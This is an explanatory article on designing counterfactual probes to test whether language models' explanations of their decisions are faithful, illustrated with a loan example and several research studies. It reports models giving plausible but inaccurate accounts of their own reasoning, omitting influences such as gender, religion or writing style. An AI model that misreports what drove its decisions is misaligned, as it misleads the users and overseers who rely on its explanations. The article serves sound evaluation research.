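# Choosing counterfactual probes to test whether a model's explanation is faithful

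## What a counterfactual probe tests

A counterfactual probe is a changed version of an input that a tester runs on an AI model to check an explanation of the model's behaviour. The explanation implies how the model would respond to the change, and the tester checks whether it responds that way. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight language model from Google, misread a short piece of code. The code defined a function randomNum(max, min), and the model answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. One explanation is that the parameter names caused the error, because "max" and "min" suggest the two ends of a range. If so, neutral names should remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters a and b, left the arithmetic unchanged and sampled the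 model again. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the neutral ones.

The *target model* is the model whose decision is at issue. The code with its parameters renamed is a *probe*, and each sampled response to a probe is a *draw*. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Karvonen and colleagues therefore took 30 draws instead of one.

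An *explanation* is a claim about why the target model gave its output. It may come from a tool applied to the model or from the model itself. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) calls the second kind a self-explanation. Karvonen and colleagues restrict the word "explanation" to claims about behaviour that counterfactual experiments can test, which excludes accounts of the model's internal computation or of the training data behind the behaviour. That restriction suits the choice of probes, though it has a drawback.

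Earlier messages in a chat can bias even a simple probe. Madsen and colleagues asked Meta's Llama2 whether a candidate with a biology degree suited a senior software job. When it answered no, they asked it for a small edit to the résumé that would change the answer to yes, and it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They tested the edited résumé in a new chat session, since in the old one the model might have answered yes only because they had already asked for a yes.

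### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can easily have one without the other. A system trained on explanations that people wrote learns to write similar ones, but nothing in that training ties the text to the system's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

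Lenders have legal reasons to care whether an explanation is accurate or merely sounds right. In its commentary on the rules for credit denials, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that whoever runs an automated credit assessment must describe the procedure and principles actually applied.

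*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a plausible explanation that failed a counterfactual test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given a driving dilemma in which carrying straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model carried straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, the model swerved into the men, although the principle doesn't depend on sex and implies carrying straight on in both cases. Mayne and colleagues took only one response per input, so chance could account for a single reversal, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

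Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with the model's behaviour, because reading the explanation more closely cannot settle the question. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. For many models, outsiders can also see only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The comparison relies on the principle that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model does on related inputs, which researchers call counterfactual simulatability.

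In the late 2010s, before today's chatbots, many explanations took the form of highlighted words, and researchers could test them by erasing those words and seeing whether the model's decision changed. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that explanations in free prose don't mark any words to erase. In 2023, two groups tested such explanations by adding to the input instead. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words. In one example, a model had to say how the phrase "a tall person in a suit" relates to a description of a man in a black suit. Adding "blue" before "suit" changed its answer from neutral to contradiction, but the model explained that a man is not a tall person and didn't mention the colour. Turpin and colleagues planted hints, such as a suggested answer.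 According to Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Turpin's group judged the model's reasoning unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Both tests check whether an explanation mentions something the tester added. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that an explanation that copied the entire input would therefore always pass the inserted-word test. By 2026, Karvonen and colleagues were describing planted hints as a narrow setting, with one known cue and one predefined outcome, and Mayne and colleagues were arguing that tests of this kind become less informative as models become harder to mislead.

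### Decision rules, and what they leave out

Any neural network implements a *decision rule*, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes as a relationship between input and output. The target model's decision rule is the mapping from inputs to outputs that it actually follows over the range of inputs being considered. An explanation is faithful in this behavioural sense if it correctly states what the output depends on.

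Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, by number of white pixels or by location, and any of these rules would work well on new pictures made the same way. When the experimenters moved the objects to other positions, the network's performance fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location.

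The drawback of the behavioural sense is that two quite different computations count as the same rule if they always give the same outputs. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one internal path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Asked how it got there, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This is false as an account of the computation but hard to fault as an account of behaviour, because both methods give the same sum wherever both work correctly. Only a sum that one of them gets wrong could distinguish them by output alone. Anthropic's researchers found the discrepancy by looking at the model's internal states.

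Jacovi and Goldberg list, among the assumptions behind faithfulness tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The addition case shows how this assumption can fail. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that tests which change inputs measure the self-consistency of a model's outputs, not faithfulness. This seems right if faithfulness means fidelity to the model's inner workings. It is a weaker objection to testing a claim like "the parameter names caused the error", which is already about what happens when the names change. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, state the general limit that a behavioural criterion supports conclusions only about differences that show up in behaviour. They also ask that a check be able to refute the explanation it checks, which a well-chosen probe can do for a behavioural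 claim.

In lending, the part a probe leaves out can matter a good deal. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of white Americans. The names made no difference to approvals, so for those inputs "the decision does not depend on the name" is a faithful explanation in the behavioural sense. Yet the models' internal states still carried the racial signal, and amplifying it at sensitive layers reversed nearly all the decisions in some conditions. No probe would have revealed that signal while it had no effect on the output. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that an attacking model could reword the prompt until bias against applicants with Black-associated names appeared. A probe could catch this bias if the tester's range of inputs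 included such reworded prompts.

Siegel and colleagues distinguish a further question, whether a model's answer causally depends on reasoning it wrote beforehand. Testing this requires interfering with the written reasoning, not just changing the original input.

### The loan example

Suppose a target model approves a loan for an applicant with a high income, an address in a favoured postcode and long tenure in the same job. The explanation is "approved because income is high". We can read this as the decision rule R0: approve if and only if income is high.

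The approval also fits other rules. A *rival rule* is one that fits the original decision but would make the explanation unfaithful. Take two of them:

- R1: approve if and only if the postcode is favoured.
- R2: approve if and only if income is high and tenure is long.

If the model follows R1, the explanation is wrong because income plays no part in the decision. If it follows R2, income matters, but the explanation is still wrong because it omits that a high income alone does not get anyone a loan. Suppose also that the model follows its rule, R1 or R2, in 90% of draws and gives the opposite decision in the other 10%.

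Each of the three features can take two values, which makes eight possible applicants. The table gives the decision under each rule, before the 10% of contrary draws.

| Income | Postcode | Tenure | R0 | R1 | R2 | What the input separates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high | favoured | long | approve | approve | approve | nothing (the original) |
| high | favoured | short | approve | approve | deny | R2 from R0 and R1 |
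| high | not favoured | long | approve | deny | approve | R1 from R0 and R2 |
| high | not favoured | short | approve | deny | deny | R0 from R1 and R2 |
| low | favoured | long | deny | approve | deny | R1 from R0 and R2 |
| low | favoured | short | deny | approve | deny | R1 from R0 and R2 |
| low | not favoured | long | deny | deny | deny | nothing |
| low | not favoured | short | deny | deny | deny | nothing |

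Three of the eight inputs do not distinguish R1 from R2: the original, and the two applicants who lack both the income and the postcode. A tester can easily pick one of these by accident. To see whether income matters, for example, they might write up an applicant with low income, a poor postcode and a new job. The model would deny this applicant with 90% probability under either rule, so a denial does not show that income matters, even though it looks like confirmation. A thousand more draws would give a more precise estimate of that probability, but no evidence about which rule the model follows.

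The other five inputs distinguish some of the rules, though not equally well. Changing only income is probably the most natural probe. It exposes the postcode rule, because a model that follows R1 still approves, but it can't separate R0 from R2, because the model denies under both. The only input that distinguishes R0 from both R1 and R2 is an applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure. The probability of approval for this applicant is 0.9 under R0 and 0.1 under R1 or R2, so a single approval is nine times as likely if the explanation is faithful as it is under either rival. A single draw can still mislead, because one in ten goes against the rule.

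Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other, citing the same debt-to-income ratio both times. This looks like R1 with religion in place of the postcode, but with only one response to each version, the flip could be chance. The better evidence is that over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. Religion changes only a few of those decisions, and detecting an effect that small takes far more draws than detecting any effect in the table.

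With three features, a tester can write out every case and pick out the useful ones. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million combinations, and an application written in ordinary prose has no fixed list of features. Every draw takes time or money, so before running anything, the tester has to work out which inputs the explanation and its rivals imply different outputs for, and which of those inputs are worth the draws. The answer depends on which rivals the tester has in mind. The applicant with low income, an unfavoured postcode and long tenure doesn't distinguish the explanation from R1 or R2, but would be one of the best probes available against the rival "approve if and only if tenure is long".

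## Turning an explanation into predictions and naming its rivals

The loan explanation, "approved because income is high", implies a decision for all eight applicants only on the strict "if and only if" reading behind R0. It could instead mean that a high income is enough, which implies approval for every high earner and nothing about anyone else, or that a high income is necessary, which implies denial for every low earner and nothing about the rest. The choice of reading can decide whether the explanation is faithful. If a model follows R2 and approves only high earners with long tenure, the "necessary" reading is true and the strict reading is false. A tester therefore has to settle what the explanation implies for each probe before running any of them.

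### Predictions and "cannot tell"

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this step into a measurement. They were the first to apply counterfactual simulatability, an older idea, to explanations in free prose. A *simulator*, which can be a person or another model, reads the original input, the target model's output and the explanation. For each probe, it then either infers an output or reports that it cannot tell. In symbols, the simulator is a function h from probes to O ∪ {⊥}, where O is the set of possible outputs and ⊥ means "cannot tell".

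In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

Chen and colleagues score an explanation on two measures. *Precision* is the share of correct predictions among the probes that got a definite one:

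precision = (probes where h(x) matches the target model's output) / (probes where h(x) ≠ ⊥)

*Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of those probes. An explanation that settles questions on many subjects scores higher than one that settles ten versions of the same question.

On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a general-knowledge dataset, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% to 84%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect bad explanations. How convincing people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision (0.01).

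Precision excludes every probe marked "cannot tell", so it doesn't penalize vague explanations. "Approved after weighing the applicant's overall profile" implies no particular decision for any applicant, so no probe can contradict it and its precision is undefined. An explanation that covers only a few obvious cases can score 100%. Generality doesn't fully correct for this, because it measures how much the probes with definite predictions differ from each other, not how many there are. It helps to report the share of probes with definite predictions as well. On StrategyQA that share was below 60%, even though Chen and colleagues had asked for probes that the explanation would give a definite prediction for.

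Simulators also disagree about what an explanation implies. One model explained that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some simulators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer on whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it shows the model comparing lifespans. Others disagreed because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told their simulators to infer an output only if the explanation, combined with common sense, logically entails one. Even with this instruction, agreement between people was moderate on one dataset and only fair on another. Common sense can also mislead a simulator about a model that lacks it. For example, a model that doesn't class pigs as omnivores could consistently claim that omnivores can use chopsticks and that pigs can't.

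### What the explanation adds to a guess

A simulator may predict correctly without any help from the explanation. Most people, for example, would guess that a lender turns down someone with a low income, a poor postcode and a new job. In the two-phase protocol, the simulator therefore predicts the target model's output first without the explanation and then with it, and the tester records the change in accuracy. Mayne and colleagues' normalized simulatability gain is a rescaled version of this change. Because the simulator has to guess every time, a vague explanation doesn't increase its accuracy.

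*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the protocol to compare six kinds of explanation. The study took 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Both questions in a pair concern the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions have no answer in it. Three small open-weight models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, answered both questions. The explanation of the first answer came either from the model itself or from a tool that picks out the most influential parts of the passage. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's second answer, both with and without the explanation.

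| Explanation given to the simulator | Gain in exactly correct predictions, across the three models (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word, quoted | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation the model wrote after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential parts, reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
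| Most influential word, quoted | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning looks by far the most useful, but I-know-the-passage effects inflate these gains.

The prompts in Hong and Roth's appendix give GPT-5-mini the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence or a chain of reasoning can therefore help by passing on some of the passage, whether or not it describes how the model decided. Their controls support this reading. For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence still added 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential one. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini was predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when it was predicting the other two models, so roughly three-quarters of the benefit had little to do with Llama in particular. A tester can avoid much of this problem by showing the simulator the full text of every probe, and can measure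 what remains by swapping in another model's explanation.

The average gain also doesn't show that the explanation sometimes made predictions worse. Llama's reasoning corrected 332 of the 1,204 predictions but made 43 wrong that had been right without it.

### Tests drawn from the explanation's own claims

Hong and Roth picked the second question at random from those on the same passage, so an explanation could easily have no bearing on it. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) instead write probes to fit the explanation, for AI players of Crafter, a survival game about gathering resources and making tools. They trained one player to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. An explanation might be that a player made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. A language model reads the explanation and writes five tests, each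 with a claim, an edit to the game state and the action that the claim implies after the edit. The score is the share of tests in which the player takes that action.

Kim and colleagues also built a system called FAX, which runs similar checks on a draft explanation and removes the claims that fail. Its explanations scored 0.46 over 41 scenarios, against 0.20 for the best alternative. When the system reflected on its draft without running any tests, the score was only 0.18. FAX has an advantage on this benchmark because its explanations can mention edits it has already tried, which makes a test that repeats one of them easy. Kim and colleagues cut the credit for copied edits to 0.3 on a separate benchmark of tabular data, but the Crafter score counts every correct prediction equally.

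The tabular results also show why the guess without an explanation matters. A language model that explained the decisions with no tools for examining the target model scored 0.74, slightly above FAX's 0.70. The datasets were well known, so the language model could probably guess which features mattered.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that tests written for one explanation can be easier than tests written for another. Suppose the loan model follows R2, ignoring the occasional draws that contradict it. The strict explanation, R0, implies a decision for all seven probes and gets five right, or 71%. A more cautious explanation, "the model never approves anyone with a low income", implies a decision only for the four low earners and gets all four right, or 100%. R0 is also right about those four. It scores lower only because it also implies decisions for the three high earners, two of whom the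 model denies.

A tester who wants to rank explanations should therefore score them all on the same probes. Kim and colleagues suggest adding such a fixed set to their benchmark. Tailored probes are usually better for deciding whether one particular explanation is faithful, because that explanation will have no bearing on many of the probes in a fixed set.

However, tailored probes tend to miss omissions, because testers who work from an explanation will mostly edit the things it mentions. In the loan example, they would lower the income, which can't expose R2, and nothing in the explanation would prompt them to edit the tenure. To find that error, they have to ask what might be true if the explanation were false.

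### Omitted influences and false citations

An explanation can leave out something that influenced the decision, or cite something that did not. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call these failures incompleteness and unsoundness. They divide an input into concepts, such as a candidate's age or gender, and call the concepts that the explanation cites as influences the *credit set*. An explanation is complete if the credit set includes every concept that has a causal effect on the answer, and sound if it includes only such concepts.

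An earlier experiment by Matton and colleagues on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 illustrates incompleteness. The model had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in more than 80% of cases and age in more than 60%, but never gender.

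In the loan example, the explanation is sound but incomplete under R2, and unsound and incomplete under R1. If the model approved everyone, the explanation would be unsound without omitting anything.

The tester can look for omissions by keeping everything the explanation cites and changing everything else. In the loan example, this gives the applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure, and this probe separates R0 from both rivals. The tester can look for false citations by changing what the explanation cites and keeping the rest, which gives the applicant with a low income, a favoured postcode and long tenure. These edits are harder to make when the input is ordinary prose. Luo and colleagues delete uncited concepts from questions so that those concepts can't influence the answer, but they warn that deleting one concept can change the meaning of what remains.

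Both failures are common enough to be worth testing for. Luo and colleagues compared how strongly each concept affected Qwen3.5-27B's answers with how often its explanations cited that concept, using a sample of 100 questions designed to elicit social biases. They counted 12 omitted influences and 25 false citations.

Changing one factor at a time can miss factors the model uses. Suppose the model approves anyone who has a high income or long tenure. It still approves an applicant with both if we lower only the income or shorten only the tenure. An explanation that cites income would then look false, and tenure would look irrelevant, even though the model uses both. The model denies the applicant only when we lower the income and shorten the tenure together.

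An explanation can cite the right factors and still give wrong predictions. For example, it might correctly cite income but put the cut-off at £50,000 when the model's cut-off is £30,000. Testing an applicant who earns £40,000 would expose the mistake, because that income falls between the two cut-offs.

### Listing the rivals

Three yes-or-no features give eight possible applicants, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible decision rules. Half of these, 128, approve the original applicant. One of the 128 is R0, and the strict explanation is unfaithful if the model follows any of the other 127, which include R1 and R2.

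Many of the 127 are bizarre, so a tester can give them little weight. A simple way to find the plausible ones is to edit the explanation by dropping a factor it cites, adding one it doesn't, swapping one for another, or replacing "and" with "or". These edits produce R1, R2 and the either-or rule above, but they can't produce a rule based on something the tester never thought of as a feature.

A language model can suggest some of the rival explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues sorted the inputs in a dataset into ten clusters, took three from each and had a language model propose concepts that might influence the decision. They showed it only these 30 inputs and none of the target model's responses. For loan applications, the proposals that held up in testing included gender, command of English and formality of writing. Few people would think of writing style as a rival to "approved because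 income is high", but two of Google's Gemma 3 models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones.

Results vary from run to run. Of five runs on one model, the method found a gender effect in all five and an English-proficiency effect in four. Merging the proposals from several runs should therefore catch more influences, though any that are missing from all of them will still go untested.

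The list of rivals also depends on the range of inputs. If every high earner who applies to this lender has been in the same job for years, R0 and R2 always give the same output, so R2 is not a rival worth testing. *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath) proves a general result of this kind: if inputs that share an explanation can still get different outputs, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. The tester should therefore fix the range before listing the rivals.

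### Prior weights and the catch-all

Some rivals are more likely than others. A tester can express this with *prior weights*, which are probabilities that add up to 100% and are assigned before running any probe.

Past results offer a rough starting point. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options described by four attributes, such as a drug's safety and efficacy, and name the attribute that mattered most. They inferred the main driver of each choice from a statistical model fitted to thousands of the same language model's other choices. The named attribute matched the inferred one 61% of the time, ranging from 37% to 85% depending on the language model and the subject. When they included an attribute chosen to be irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, it was the inferred driver in less than 2% of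 cases. This supports giving very little weight to rivals that cite plainly irrelevant attributes.

R0 is a stronger claim than the ones Freedman and Toni checked, because it makes income the only influence, not just the largest. Suppose the tester gives R0 a probability of 50%, and R1 and R2 20% each. The remaining 10% goes to a *catch-all*, the hypothesis that the model follows some unlisted rule. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, include such a hypothesis because the correct one may not be among those under consideration. The tester has to judge how much weight to give it. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), a particle physics paper, gives unconceived explanations a modest probability based on experience in similar contexts. A tester could likewise consider how often earlier audits found an unlisted rule.

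After each result, the tester updates the weights using Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight by the probability of that result under its hypothesis and then rescaling them all to add up to 100%. The catch-all doesn't predict a single output. Of its 125 unlisted rules, 63 approve the applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure, and 62 deny them. If all 125 are equally likely, the chance of approval under the catch-all is about one half. The table shows how the weights change when the model approves this applicant.

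| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Chance of approval | Weight after one approval | Weight after ten approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0 (faithful) | 50% | 0.9 | 83% | 91% |
| R1 | 20% | 0.1 | 4% | 0% |
| R2 | 20% | 0.1 | 4% | 0% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 0.5 | 9% | 9% |

Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, point out that the denial of a theory is the disjunction of all its alternatives, and that even implausible alternatives can matter. Here the catch-all has only a tenth of the weight, but including it nearly halves the strength of the evidence. With only R1 and R2 as rivals, one approval would be nine times as likely under R0 as under the rivals. With the catch-all included, the average chance of approval if the explanation is unfaithful is 18%, so one approval is five times as likely under R0.

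Ten approvals nearly rule out R1 and R2 but leave the catch-all at 9%, because about half of the unlisted rules also approve this applicant. Only a different probe can separate those rules from R0. A tester who treated each draw as an independent coin flip under the catch-all would wrongly reduce its weight to almost nothing.

Eliminating the listed rivals therefore does not establish the explanation. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* makes the general point that such an inference is unwarranted if there is reason to think that plausible alternatives remain unconceived. Leaving out the catch-all can even make a tester more confident in a false explanation. Suppose the model really approves any application in a formal style, and all the tester's applications are formal. The tester considers only R0, R1 and R2, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. They run the omission probe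 and the false-citation probe five times each and get ten approvals. Under R0, about half of these should have been denials. Under R1, about the same number should have been, but in the other half, and under R2, nearly all of them should have been. All three rules fit the results very badly, but Bayes' rule compares them only with each other, so the tester's confidence that the explanation is faithful rises from 50% to 67%.

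If the catch-all starts with 10% of the weight, the same ten approvals put more than 99% there, because about a quarter of the unlisted rules approve both applicants. The tester can then conclude that the explanation is unfaithful but doesn't yet know which rule the model follows. In Wenmackers and Romeijn's framework, a newly proposed rule takes its weight from the catch-all and leaves the ratios among the older rules unchanged. "Approve everyone" is an obvious candidate because it fits all eight applicants. It is also wrong, but the tester would need an informally written application to discover that.

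## Building the pool of candidate probes

The *candidate pool* is the set of probes from which a tester chooses. In the last example, every application in the pool was formal, so no choice among them could have exposed the formality rule. Testers can build a pool by inserting words, planting hints, editing one feature, borrowing real cases or asking the target model for an edit. An investigating agent can also write probes in response to earlier results. These methods catch different errors, so a pool built with only one of them will miss some that the others would catch.

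### Inserted words and planted hints

A random word is about the easiest probe to generate. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families by inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs in three datasets of test questions. Most of the sentences read badly, so the researchers had a language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rate how natural each sounded, and kept the top 5%. They ran 20,000 of these insertions on each dataset. They always took the target model's most probable output, so that random sampling could not change an answer.

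One text describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building. Asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors, Qwen2.5-72B gave 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle it. When the text described the building as "greyish", the model gave 93.8% probability to "yes". It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and didn't mention the colour. Few testers would think to check the building's colour, but random insertion can find such influences because it doesn't require guessing what matters.

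However, most insertions don't change the model's answer. On a dataset about sentences that violate common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence, because nearly every rule a tester would list implies that inserting "greyish" makes no difference to the answer.

How rare the influential words are can even affect which explanations look best. The word-insertion test originally measured the share of influential words that the explanations mentioned, which is why copying out the whole input earned a perfect score. Siegel and colleagues call a measure gameable if a model can score well on it even though its mentions have no statistical connection to what influenced it. They prefer to correlate mentions with influence, because unrelated mentions then score zero on average. If each word either changes the answer or doesn't, the correlation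 is

φ = √k · (T − F) / √[(kT + F) · (k(1 − T) + 1 − F)]

where T is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, F is the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and k is the number of influential words for each uninfluential one.

Suppose a model's long explanations mention 80% of the influential words and 20% of the others, while its short ones mention 40% and 2%. If half of the inserted words are influential, the long explanations score 0.60 and the short ones 0.47. If only 1.4% are influential, the same long explanations score 0.17 and the short ones 0.28, so changing the pool reverses the ranking. Siegel and colleagues saw this effect when Qwen2.5-72B scored as more faithful after they told it to be concise. Their alternative measure, F-AUROC, uses explanations of several lengths and combines the two mention rates in a way that doesn't depend on the share of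 influential words. On this measure, larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family.

Even so, Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained to do well on such tests could learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs. Mixing several kinds of edit makes this strategy less effective.

A planted hint is easier to interpret than a random word, because the tester knows in advance which answer it favours. In the loan example, the tester could add a note that the branch manager expects a denial. If the model reliably switches to denial, then R0, R1 and R2 are all wrong, since none of them depends on the note. If the model still approves, the tester learns very little, because all three rules imply approval.

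This second result is becoming the usual one as models become harder to mislead. Mayne and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic admits that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Hints still belong in the pool when real inputs contain them. For example, if loan officers attach their opinions to applications, the tester should find out whether those opinions affect the model's decision.

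### Edits to one concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), the source of the nursing experiment described earlier, used a language model to write the edits. This model first lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and suggests plausible alternative values for each. It then rewrites the question, changing one concept's value or removing the information about it, and leaves everything else alone. The target model answers each version several times.

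Matton and colleagues measure a concept's effect by how far the edits shift the distribution of answers:

effect of C on question x = average over alternative values c′ of D( P(answer | x with c′) ‖ P(answer | x) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In the nursing example, swapping the genders raised the 54-year-old's chance of selection from 26% to 70%, a divergence of 0.61 bits.

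With few draws, this formula can give a large value even when the edit has no effect. Suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time both before and after an edit. In five draws of each version, it might answer yes twice before the edit and four times after it. The formula then gives 0.48 bits, not far below the effect of gender, although the true effect is zero. Averaging over many concepts doesn't help, because the divergence is never negative and so the errors can't cancel. If an answer appears in the draws after the edit but in none of the draws before it, the estimate is infinite.

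Matton and colleagues therefore pool the evidence across questions. They fit one Bayesian hierarchical regression to the answers to all the original and edited questions, assuming that concepts of the same category have effects of similar size throughout the dataset. If changes of gender shift the answers to many questions, a shift on one more question counts as probably real. If changes of clothing almost never matter, the same shift counts as mostly noise, and the regression shrinks it towards zero. The regression pools only the size of the effects and not their direction, because a gender bias can favour the first candidate in one question and the second in another.

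They then compare each concept's effect with how often the model's explanations cite it. Within each question, they rescale both quantities to have the same spread, so that the slope of a line fitted to the points equals the correlation between the two quantities. A question may contain only a handful of concepts, too few for a reliable slope, so they pool the slopes with a second hierarchical regression. The typical slope is the dataset's faithfulness score.

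The method can reveal omissions that nobody planted. Matton and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions that an earlier team had designed to elicit social bias. As expected, the explanations left out the influence of bias. They also left out the influence of safety measures, an omission that earlier work on the dataset had not reported. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

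Pooling has two drawbacks for a tester who wants to check one explanation of one decision. It requires a batch of similar decisions, and it tends to shrink a real effect that occurs only in that decision. When a single decision is important, it is safer to take more draws than to pool across more decisions.

Edits can also produce contradictory inputs. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change without affecting the others. When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on other datasets, it produced a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40. In a driving dilemma, it put the passengers on the pedestrian crossing and the pedestrians inside the car, so that the wrong people died in each outcome. A target model's response to such a contradiction may have little to do with how it treats ordinary cases.

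### Real neighbouring cases

Mayne and colleagues identify three pitfalls in how earlier researchers chose counterfactuals. Changing a single concept can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors interact. Random insertions and unconstrained rewriting can produce irrelevant or incoherent probes. Probes too far from the original test the model's knowledge of the world instead of its explanation. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. A simulator then has to predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a faithful explanation of the first answer doesn't include the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

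Their solution is to use existing cases. They took six tabular datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and sorted numerical features into ranges. For each record, they looked for neighbours, meaning other records that differed in at most two features, and skipped the record if it had fewer than ten. They selected neighbours with a mixture of true outcomes and turned each record into a short prose description. A seventh dataset, of driving dilemmas, has no fixed features, so they generated its scenarios and paired scenarios that had the same types of people in different numbers. They took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, for a total of 7,000.

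Eighteen models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models acted as simulators and predicted each answer to the neighbouring case, first without the explanation and then with it. The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

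For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%, meaning the explanations removed about a third of the simulators' errors. Across the 18 models, NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

Only a small part of these gains depends on the model explaining itself, and much of the benefit comes from information that any competent model could have supplied. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, NSG fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3.

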